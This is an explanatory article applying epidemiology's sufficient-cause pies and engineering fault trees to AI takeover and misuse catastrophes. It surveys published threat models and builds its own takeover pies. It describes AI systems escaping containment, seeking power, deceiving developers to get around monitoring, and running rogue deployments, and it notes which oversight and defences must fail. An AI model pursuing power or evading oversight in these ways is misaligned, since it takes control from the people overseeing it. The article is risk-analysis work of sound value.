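# Sufficient causes of AI takeover and AI misuse catastrophes

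## What is a sufficient-cause pie?

A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce an outcome, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. Epidemiologists use the idea to explain disease, drawing each set as a pie with one slice per condition. A disease that can arise in several ways gets several pies. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have listed conditions using the same logic, which some of them took from engineering. Their lists cover two main kinds of disaster, neither of which has happened. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over human affairs that humans did not intend and cannot take back. In a misuse catastrophe, people deliberately cause large-scale harm with the help of AI. The conditions include dangerous capabilities, goals that differ from what a system's developers and users intend, malicious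 users, decisions to deploy a system, failures of the people or software monitoring it, and missing defences in the wider world.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced the model in his 1976 paper "Causes". Earlier definitions in his field dealt with one factor at a time. *Educational note*, a primer on types of causes, cites Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, under which a factor causes a disease if the disease becomes less common when exposure to the factor decreases. Rothman started from combinations of factors. He defined a cause as any act, event or state of nature that, alone or together with other causes, initiates or permits a sequence leading to the effect. The word "permits" extends the definition to conditions that do nothing by themselves, such as an unlocked door.

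*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005), a later statement of the model, begins with a light switch. Children learn to think of the switch as the cause of the light because flipping it turns the light on. But flipping it does nothing if a storm has brought down the power line or the bulb has burned out. People credit the switch because it is usually the last part of the mechanism to be put in place. It is similarly easy to mistake the user's request or the system's final command for the cause of an AI incident, because it is the most visible part of what went wrong.

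Rothman and Greenland define a component cause as an event, condition or characteristic that preceded the disease and without which, other conditions being fixed, the disease would not have occurred when it did. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of components that inevitably produces the disease, where "minimal" means that every component is needed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* expresses this with a variable Y that is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, so that leaving out any one component changes Y from 1 to 0. A component that appears in every sufficient cause of an outcome is a necessary cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the bacterium behind tuberculosis, which is a component of every pie for the disease but is never sufficient by itself.

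Minimality applies to one pie at a time. Removing a component disables that pie, but the same person may have a second pie that is complete or nearly complete. Suzuki (2025) writes in *Unraveling Causality* that a person can be at risk from no sufficient cause, from one, or from several at once. Suzuki also links Rothman's components to the philosopher J. L. Mackie's "INUS condition", which is not enough by itself but is an indispensable part of a set that is enough, when other sets could also produce the same effect.

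Rothman and Greenland's main illustration is a broken hip. Someone suffers a head injury that permanently damages their balance. Many years later they fall while walking down an icy path and break a hip. The injury and the ice are components of the same sufficient cause, and the person's shoes, their weight, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail may be too. The components did not have to act at the same time, so a choice made early in an AI system's training could belong to the same pie as a mistake made long after its release. A component can also be the absence of something, such as the handrail, which might have kept the person upright.

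People tend to single out as "the" cause whichever component happens to vary around them. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland imagine a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees the trait in only one, and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, and there is no sensible way to divide responsibility between them. *The causal pie model*, which applies the idea to evolutionary biology, counts five factors behind the lights in a house and calls each of them 100 percent causal, for a total of 500 percent. Similarly, if every AI developer had equally weak oversight, the differences between their safety records would come from other factors, and oversight would appear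 to matter little.

### Reading a set of pies

An outcome occurs when every component of at least one of its pies is present, so the components within a pie are joined by AND, and the pies are joined by OR.

| Pie | Components |
|---|---|
| Pie 1 | A, B, C |
| Pie 2 | A, B, D |
| Pie 3 | A, E, F |

If letters side by side stand for AND and a plus sign stands for OR, the table becomes

Y = ABC + ABD + AEF.

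A is a necessary cause because it appears in all three pies. B is shared by Pies 1 and 2, but it is not necessary, because Pie 3 does not include it. C, D, E and F each appear in only one pie.

The pies also show which components must be removed to prevent the outcome. Removing A is enough, because every pie contains it. If A can't be removed, the smallest alternative is to remove B, which blocks Pies 1 and 2, and either E or F, which blocks Pie 3. If B can't be removed either, prevention requires removing C, D, and either E or F. It therefore matters whether AI takeover and misuse share components, because a measure against a shared component works on both pathways, not just one.

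### Fault trees

Engineers arrived at the same structure with the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. Branches meet at gates. An AND gate lets the fault through only if all its inputs are present, while an OR gate needs just one. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), which updates a 1981 handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies the method to systems including pressure tanks and spacecraft propulsion.

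The conditions at the bottom of the tree are its basic events. A cut set is any combination of basic events that can cause the top event, and a minimal cut set is one that stops being a cut set if any event is removed. A minimal cut set is the same thing as a causal pie. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* uses Rothman's word when it describes minimal cut sets as the smallest combinations "sufficient to cause the top event".

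Getting from a tree to its pies takes only a little algebra. Suppose the top event needs A and also one of two further things: either B together with C or D, or else E together with F. As a formula,

Y = A(B(C + D) + EF).

Multiplying out the brackets gives ABC + ABD + AEF, the three pies in the table. Sometimes it also produces a set with an unnecessary component. If AB and ABC both appear, A and B are sufficient without C, so ABC drops out.

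*Fault Diagnosis and Maintenance Countermeasures of Transverse Drainage Pipe in Subway Tunnel* gives a real example of this kind. Its fault tree for a blocked drainage pipe has seven basic events and reduces to x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇. The pipe can be blocked by x₁ alone, by x₂, x₃ and x₄ together, or by x₅, x₆ and x₇ together. This makes x₁ a single point of failure, which engineers usually look for first.

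Fault trees make some things easier to see than a row of pies does. An engineer can invert the tree into a "success tree" and read off the smallest groups of events whose prevention rules out the top event. NASA suggests calling these groups "minimal prevention sets". For the three pies above, A alone is one such set, and B with E is another. NASA also warns about cut sets made up of identical parts, since one manufacturing defect can disable three identical valves that were meant as separate safeguards. The warning seems to apply equally to three copies of one AI model set to monitor a fourth.

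Removing a component of one pie can also help complete another. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, one of the five pies contains a certain exposure and another contains its absence, so removing the exposure disables the first pie and supplies a missing slice of the second. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, an early fault tree for an AI disaster, discuss a measure that might have both effects. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, but the enhanced humans might also build an unsafe one.

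A fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, so it is not meant to be complete. It also treats the top event as something that either happens or does not. This causes little difficulty for a burst tank, but for AI the analyst has to define exactly what the top event is.

### Which outcome?

Barrett and Baum left the phrase "major global catastrophe" in their top event mostly undefined because they considered what counts as one to be a difficult moral question. Their one exception was to assume that a superintelligence able to dominate the world would not be a catastrophe merely by existing, though they acknowledged that others might disagree.

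The assumption affects how many slices the pie has. Near its top, their tree has six conditions that must all hold, so the pie has six slices. Three concern whether a superintelligence arises and gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and three concern whether it then acts unsafely. If the top event were instead humanity's loss of control, the pie for the same AI would need only the first three.

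Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more precise set of outcomes. They distinguish three permanent endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, along with any realistic way of regaining it. People might still be numerous and prosperous.

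The endpoints can overlap, but each needs its own explanation because none is just a bigger version of another. Extinction needs an especially demanding explanation because people live in many places, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after their institutions had gone. An AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would cause extinction only if some further mechanism reached all the survivors.

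Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain of steps for routes that pass through a catastrophe: a hazardous process affects the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails. They add that some steps may happen together, and that a permanent endpoint could arrive during the catastrophe itself.

A more severe outcome can require additional components. When one outcome includes another, as extinction includes the deaths of more than 50 people, any set of conditions sufficient for the worse outcome is also sufficient for the lesser one, so every pie for the worse outcome contains a complete pie for the lesser one. If A, B and C are enough for a catastrophe from which people could recover, a pie for irreversible collapse might be ABCR, where R is the failure to recover. A pie for extinction would also need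 whatever eliminates the survivors. Evidence for A, B and C is evidence for the recoverable catastrophe, but R needs a separate argument.

Permanent disempowerment does not fit neatly into this nesting, because it need not involve mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route in which people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose agency, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Each decision to delegate could be reasonable at the time. This loss is awkward to show in a fault tree, where an event either happens or doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but set no threshold, so anyone who puts disempowerment at the top of a tree has to decide how much lost influence qualifies.

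California's legislators drew their line much lower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will materially contribute to one of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

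- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law puts misuse and loss of control under one threshold, and its wording fits the pie model well. The AI model only has to "materially contribute", so it can be one component among many, and the lack of meaningful oversight is an absence much like the missing handrail. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. As a rough test, the AI doesn't belong in the pie if the same information would be available without it.

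The threshold and the three endpoints cover different outcomes. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property could meet California's definition without coming close to a permanent loss for humanity. Gradual disempowerment could be permanent yet fall outside the definition if no single incident killed or injured enough people or did enough damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

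Comparing takeover with misuse raises the same difficulty. By definition, humans cannot take back the power they lose in an AI takeover, so failed recovery is part of that outcome. A misuse catastrophe only has to be large. This difference between the two lists comes entirely from the definitions, so it doesn't show that failed recovery is peculiar to takeover. A misuse catastrophe that permanently ended civilization would also require failed recovery.

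### The unknown slice

Rothman and Greenland write that, for biological effects, most and sometimes all of the components of a sufficient cause are unknown. Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never develop it, so the pies that contain smoking must also contain something else, such as a genetic susceptibility. A complete pie always produces its outcome, so the model leaves no role for chance. When two people with the same known components have different outcomes, the difference must come from components that nobody has identified.

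Suzuki notes that epidemiologists usually reserve one component for these unspecified conditions. Fault trees have a counterpart in the "undeveloped event", a branch the analyst stops following because it lies outside the scope or because the data are missing. With the reserved slices added, the earlier example becomes

Y = ABCU₁ + ABDU₂ + AEFU₃,

where each U stands for whatever else that pie requires. Leaving out the U is a strong claim. It says that A, B and C produce the outcome every time, whatever else is going on.

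In epidemiology, large numbers of cases let researchers learn something about the U. They can compare smokers who fell ill with smokers who did not, and test statistically whether two causes act together. No AI takeover or misuse catastrophe has occurred, so there are no cases to compare. Researchers have to justify including a component in an AI pie with arguments, experiments on part of the mechanism, or smaller incidents that stopped short of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social and technological conditions that may never arise. They also stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

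The California law may in time supply some of the missing evidence. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, including some incidents in which nobody was hurt. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In Rothman's terms, such a report records one component of a pie occurring without the rest. Together, these reports could show how often that component occurs, but not which other components would complete the pie.

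Causes nobody has thought of can lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger. If a pie is missing a slice, its conditions look sufficient when they are not, so the danger looks closer than it is. A missing pie leaves out a whole route to disaster, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. Adding detail to the existing pies doesn't correct for a missing one.

Rothman and Greenland point out that blocking one component prevents the cases that depend on it, even when the other components are unknown. Handrails, for example, prevent some broken hips whether or not anyone knows about the walker's old head injury. This works only if the component really belongs to the pie. Counting falls can show whether handrails make a difference, but a catastrophe that has never happened offers no cases to count, so each component has to be justified in another way.

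## What would have to come together for an AI takeover?

Several researchers have listed conditions for an AI takeover or a disaster close to one. Their lists overlap a good deal, but some researchers present their conditions as necessary, while others present theirs as only one sufficient set among several.

### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum built their fault tree around one story. People create a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own hardware or software. Each version produces a more intelligent successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement, until one or more superintelligences emerge. These gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely, and use it to cause a catastrophe. The tree has six main conditions:

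1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

In the model, each of the six conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Barrett and Baum don't extend this claim to AI disasters in general. They acknowledge that other scenarios could also do great harm, so condition 1 is necessary only for the scenario they model.

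The sixth condition may be redundant. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, condition 6 holds whenever the first three do, so the minimal set has five conditions.

The tree then breaks each condition down into the ways it could come about. Containment has two stages. The first is to limit the takeoff, which may be "hard" (too fast for people to intervene) or "soft" (slow enough that they can). Either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, which makes six basic events: h₁, h₂ and h₃ for a hard takeoff, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for a soft one. The second stage is to contain the finished superintelligence. This fails if nobody tries (n) or the AI escapes (e).

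Barrett and Baum's wording leaves the gate between the two stages unclear. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" if superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this as a takeoff whose product nobody contains, which is an AND. The second reading fits their definition better, because a superintelligence that never arises, or that stays contained, gains no decisive advantage. It gives

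Containment fails = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃)(n + e).

Multiplying this out gives 12 minimal cut sets of two events each, such as h₃e, a hard takeoff through better software followed by an escape. The OR reading would instead give eight cut sets of one event each, and even perfect containment of the superintelligence would not prevent a takeover once a takeoff had begun.

The condition that people build a seed AI expands in the same way, into seven minimal cut sets. Six are single events, such as the creation of an AI that is below human level in most respects but excellent at AI research. The seventh has three events, because emulating a human brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Combining these seven sets with the 12 from containment turns one pie into 84, even without expanding the conditions about goals.

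Those conditions are harder to expand. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure developers could build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. Developers could also take measures during the takeoff. Both gates in this part of the tree are labelled "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one measure would be enough or all of them are required. Counting the measures during takeoff as one event, there are five possible failures. If any single measure would be enough, human attempts fail only when all five fail, which is one cut set of five events. If every measure is essential, any one failure is enough, which gives five cut sets of one event each.

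### What would make an AI seek power?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put less weight on self-improvement and more on why an AI would seek power at all. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power would do for them.
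2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with great effect, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
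6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Together, the six premises are sufficient for the catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't present them as necessary, and he describes the argument as one version of the worry among others.

The premises do not translate directly into slices of a pie. Premises 1, 4 and 5 describe successive stages of one process, because if premise 5 is true, the takeover has already happened and premises 1 and 4 must also be true. Premises 2 and 3, strong incentives and difficult alignment, are better understood as risk factors. They make it more likely that somebody deploys a dangerous system, but a careless developer could deploy one even if alignment were easy. Premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the outcome is. The slices that remain are a capable planning system with misaligned goals, a decision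 to deploy it, a situation in which it seeks power, and a failure to stop it.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examined the step where the AI seeks power. The usual explanation is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. He thought that his own earlier work had left this too vague, because having some reason to seek power is different from having enough reason to try. He now lists three groups of prerequisites:

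- **Agency.** The AI can make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in this case comes from such planning. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include one for gaining power.
- **Motivation.** The AI cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentive.** Taking everything into account, the AI prefers its best plan for gaining power to its best alternative.

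Carlsmith breaks the incentive down into several factors. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of success and A (ambition) the value it places on the power it would gain. I (inhibition) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, F is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and N is the value of its best alternative. Treated as an expected value, the condition is roughly

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > N.

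Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to live on the run afterwards. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, A is 100, I is 20, F is 60 and N, which reflects how much she likes her present life, is 30. If her chance of success, p, is 50 percent, the left side is 10, which is less than N, so she doesn't steal. At 90 percent it is 66, so she does. She would steal at any chance above about 64 percent. Tighter security would lower p, and a stronger conscience would raise I. Carlsmith calls the equivalent measures for AI "option control" and "motivation control", and he thinks researchers have neglected combinations of the two.

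*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's earlier version of the scheme, traces older arguments about takeover to the assumption that a single AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. In the formula, this puts p close to 1, and I close to 0 because the AI can pick a route that avoids its inhibitions. The condition then reduces to A > N, which even a trivial goal can satisfy. Bostrom imagined an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip that takes over the world to be more certain it has succeeded. If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few routes, all five quantities matter and the conclusion is much less certain.

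Carlsmith presents the prerequisites as necessary in typical cases, with exceptions such as an AI that values power for its own sake or behaves irrationally. They are not sufficient for a takeover, because an AI could meet all of them, try to take over and fail.

### Protections that would all have to fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

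- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals.

Humanity survives if any one of these is true, written T + C + A + O. It is destroyed only if all four fail, so the pie is T′C′A′O′, where a prime marks a failure. Each slice is necessary, and together they are sufficient if the list of survival stories is complete. A fifth way to survive would add a fifth slice.

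Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of thousands of years. Protections are harder to maintain for that long, because a ban has to last and oversight has to keep working as AI systems grow more powerful. They also expect researchers to keep making AI more capable as long as it stays safe, which would undermine that safety.

However, the outcome Cappelen and colleagues consider, the destruction of humanity, differs from an AI takeover. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. In one of their stories, AI systems take over world government but otherwise leave people to flourish. They classify this as alignment, and so as survival, but it would still be a takeover if people could not take that power back. A takeover can therefore happen without the third slice of their pie.

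Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, concentrates on protections that slow an AI down. The paper sets out a chain of six steps to a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
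- **T3:** If not, it acquires the knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns knowledge into control over critical systems quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5:** Enough knowledge and control together make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6:** It uses that competence for catastrophic ends quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

In the notation of pies, Luuk's main proposition is

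Fast catastrophe = T1(T2a + T2b·T3a)T4a·T5·T6a.

Luuk calls this combination sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident. It is not minimal either. T2b only records that the agent lacks knowledge, and nobody could prevent a catastrophe by supplying it, so the bracket simplifies to T2a + T3a. T5 follows from the way Luuk defines competence, so it isn't a separate event. Even T1 is redundant, strictly speaking. T5 mentions only knowledge and control, and a less intelligent agent that quickly gained both and misused them would cause the same result. What remains is

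T2a·T4a·T6a + T3a·T4a·T6a,

two pies with three slices each: knowledge, control and the will to use them. Superintelligence matters because it makes the quick acquisition of knowledge and control more plausible. This supports Luuk's view that restricting what AI systems know and can do is a better safeguard than limiting their intelligence.

Luuk doubts T3a wherever new knowledge requires physical experiments, because these take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. In a simulation, an agent that chose hypotheses perfectly needed about 902 units of time to exhaust the possible gains in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap exists because the simulation was set up to make each physical test 100 times slower, so it illustrates the argument but isn't independent evidence for it. A second result bears on T4. Adding mandatory approvals in the digital setting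 cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because approvals take up a larger share of the faster agent's time. Luuk accepts that a purely digital route with no such approvals could still be fast.

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, uses a shorter list for a smaller event, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. A takeover would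 require much more, since the agents would have to keep running after people discovered them and gain power that nobody could take back.

### Where the lists disagree

The table groups the conditions by the part they play. A dash means that the list has no separate condition of that kind.

| List | Capability | Goals and incentives | Building and deployment | Failed protection | What the conditions are |
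|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Takeoff is possible | Human attempts at safe goals fail; AI does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it | People build a seed AI | Containment fails | Necessary and sufficient within the model |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Premise 1 | Premises 3 and 4 | Premise 2; deployment in premise 4 | Premise 5 | Sufficient |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Agency | Motivation and incentive | – | Only through the AI's chance of success | Necessary for a typical attempt |
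| Cappelen and colleagues | No technical plateau | Alignment fails | No ban on research | Oversight fails | Necessary and sufficient for destruction, if the list is complete |
| Luuk | T1, T2a or T3a, T5 | T6a | – | T4a | Sufficient for a fast catastrophe |
| METR | Means | Motive | – | Opportunity | Categories of evidence about a rogue deployment |

Every list includes capability and some form of goal or motive. In every list, protections can also prevent a takeover, although in Carlsmith's 2025 prerequisites they do so only by affecting the AI's estimate of its chances. The lists differ mainly in what counts as capability, motive or protection.

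Recursive self-improvement is essential in Barrett and Baum's model because they chose to model that route. Carlsmith's first premise only requires an AI that beats the best humans at certain tasks. Cappelen and colleagues go further and argue that superintelligence may be unnecessary, because millions of AI systems at roughly human level could pose an existential threat if they controlled large parts of the economy and the world's weapons. Self-improvement is better placed one level down the tree, as one of several inputs to an OR gate under capability.

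The lists also differ on whether one system has to dominate. In an appendix to the 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking by a single AI from cases where several AIs coordinate and cases where several go rogue independently. The last two have extra requirements, starting with all the AIs involved being misaligned. AIs that coordinate must also be capable of it, and each must prefer sharing power with the others to making a deal with humans. AIs that act independently must go rogue close enough together that people can't deal with one before the next begins. A scenario with more requirements can still be more worrying, since Carlsmith expects it to be harder to avoid being vulnerable to many AIs than to one. People would probably rely on other powerful AIs to keep the strongest in check, and they would lose that protection if the others stopped cooperating.

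Whether a takeover requires deployment depends partly on what counts as deployment. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns deployed systems, but Barrett and Baum have no deployment condition, and a seed AI in their model could take off before its developers released it. METR studied agents that companies were already using internally. Public release is therefore not necessary for a takeover. The AI must still be running somewhere and have a way to affect the world. Luuk points out that perfect intelligence and knowledge would achieve almost nothing if the AI could neither act nor communicate.

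### Why one pie is not enough

These lists mostly describe a single route, with alternatives inside some of its steps. Kaj Sotala argues that the routes are also "disjunctive", meaning that any one of them could be enough. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* covers several ways for one AI to pull ahead, including surplus hardware and a rapid increase in its speed or intelligence. It also considers groups of AIs that pull ahead together. His earlier post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists four routes to a decisive advantage. In one of them, AI systems make up a growing share of the economy, and people have ever stronger reasons to hand control to them. The routes can also combine, as when an AI that has gradually gained a lot of power later finds a way to make itself far more powerful.

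Sotala (2018) also questions whether a catastrophe requires a decisive advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* defines a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over. It might not be aiming at world takeover, and could just want more room to act and protection from stronger AIs. A major advantage can therefore complete a set of causes sufficient for a catastrophe but not for a takeover.

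*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two kinds of pathway. On the "decisive" pathway, a superintelligence connected to all critical infrastructure causes a rapid cascade across society, and each of its actions strengthens its position for the next. On the "accumulative" pathway, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems reinforce one another over a long period, wearing down society's resilience until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

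Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic destabilisation and violations of rights. Fake videos become nearly impossible to tell from real ones, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and trading algorithms make markets less stable. None of these would be an existential catastrophe alone. The fault trees described so far do not capture such a scenario well, because the outcome depends on the total damage to resilience, and different combinations of problems could reach the same total. If any four of the six problems were enough to cause a catastrophe, representing the scenario would take 15 separate pies.

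The accumulative pathway ends in collapse, and no AI has to hold power afterwards, so it is not a gradual takeover. In both cases, though, a series of changes that people could have managed one at a time becomes irreversible when added together.

### Two takeover pies

A sudden takeover needs at least these components:

- **S (skills):** An AI system, or a group of them, has abilities that would be enough for a takeover if it had ordinary access to tools and networks and nobody intervened.
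- **M (motive):** Its goals and incentives favour gaining or keeping power against human wishes.
- **A (access):** It is running with a way to affect the systems it needs.
- **O (oversight fails):** The people and software monitoring it do not stop it in time.
- **D (defences fail):** Nothing outside the developer stops it either, including secured infrastructure, governments and other AI systems.

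The set is minimal, meaning that every condition in it is needed. Without S, the attempt falls short even if nobody resists. Without M, a system that could seize power doesn't try. Without A, the system's abilities have no effect. Either oversight or defences, if they work, stop the attempt.

This result depends on how one defines skills. If S were defined as a decisive strategic advantage, O and D would be redundant, because an AI has such an advantage only if it can overcome everyone who resists. The components also affect one another. Good oversight can block an attempt, and if the AI expects this, oversight also lowers p in Carlsmith's formula and may remove the motive. Minimality allows for such links, but they mean the slices are not independent.

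Sufficiency is harder to establish. An AI with all five components might still make a mistake or run out of time, so the pie must include the unknown slice, U₁. Defining D as the failure of everything that might have stopped the takeover would remove the need for U₁ and make the pie sufficient by definition, but readers could no longer use it to see which defences matter. Carlsmith's fifth premise has the same weakness, since it states that power-seeking grows into disempowerment without listing what allows this to happen.

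The gradual version draws on Sotala's economic route and on the one Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people delegate decisions until they can't regain their influence. Its first three components are:

- **W (work):** AI systems can do most of the work on which important institutions depend.
- **T (transfer):** Those institutions hand over decisions until the systems together have decisive influence.
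- **F (failed correction):** Nobody halts the transfer while people still could.

These three are not enough, because people might still take the power back unless something prevents them. That could be either M, if the systems act to keep their influence, or dependence (N), where people can no longer run the institutions without AI and have no realistic way to relearn how. This makes two gradual pies, WTFM and WTFN.

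Both seem minimal. Without W, people could replace the systems without losing much, and the systems would struggle to resist. Without T, the systems would have no influence to keep, and without F, the process would eventually end. Adding the final shock from Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway would break minimality, because the loss of power is complete without a collapse.

Neither pie is clearly sufficient. The systems might work against one another in ways that let people regain control, and nobody has settled how much influence counts as decisive. With a slice for these unknowns in each, the pies together are

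Takeover = SMAODU₁ + WTFMU₂ + WTFNU₃.

No named component appears in all three scenarios, so none is a necessary cause on this account. Misaligned motives appear in two, the sudden takeover and the first gradual one. Ensuring that no AI system ever sought or kept power against human wishes would block both, but people could still become irreversibly dependent on well-behaved systems. Preventing all three would also require removing W, T, F or N, for example by halting the transfer of decisions in time or by keeping enough people able to run essential institutions themselves.

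## What would have to come together for a misuse catastrophe?

A misuse catastrophe requires a person who wants to cause harm on a huge scale, whereas in a takeover the AI system has the motive. There must also be a reason the person could not have caused that harm without the AI's help.

### Who does the planning?

Carlsmith's first premise requires an AI that can plan and that understands what power would do for it. Misuse doesn't require the AI to have either ability, because people can supply both. For example, an intelligence agency could use a system that is far better than any human at breaking into computers but has no aims of its own and little grasp of its situation. The agency's staff could choose the targets, decide when to act, conceal the operation and plan a response if someone noticed, while the AI carried out the tasks they gave it.

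Software without any agency has already done serious damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant in 2010. The worm had no goals and probably involved no modern AI, and the people behind it supplied all the strategy.

A misuse pie still needs a planner, and the people and the AI together have every ability on Carlsmith's list. But whether the planner is a person or an AI affects which measures work. Police can arrest a person and a developer can close an account, but neither step changes a misaligned goal inside a model. Conversely, solving alignment would not necessarily prevent misuse, because an AI that did exactly what its user wanted would also do what a malicious user wanted. Alignment blocks this pathway only if it includes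 refusing some requests.

If AI systems become highly capable before they can plan reliably, a misuse catastrophe could become possible before a takeover does, because an attacker with enough people doesn't need the AI to plan. Planning ability may already be catching up, since AI systems now do long stretches of work by themselves. This also makes misuse easier for small groups, which can direct only so many systems by hand, because the AI can replace some of the human effort.

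Even a permanent loss of power doesn't require an AI that plans, because a group of people could use AI to seize control and keep it.

### Actor, target, vector and harm

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating AI risks and a set of cyberattack models that use it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines each scenario by the actor who carries out the attack, the target that suffers the harm, and the vector, or type of attack. Its example lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so it keeps a small number that are plausible, resemble past attacks or show how AI might help.

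The amount of harm depends on four factors: how many actors there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Murray and colleagues estimate these factors without AI and then with it, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. A causal pie describes a single attack, so it corresponds mostly to the likelihood of success, which they break down into steps.

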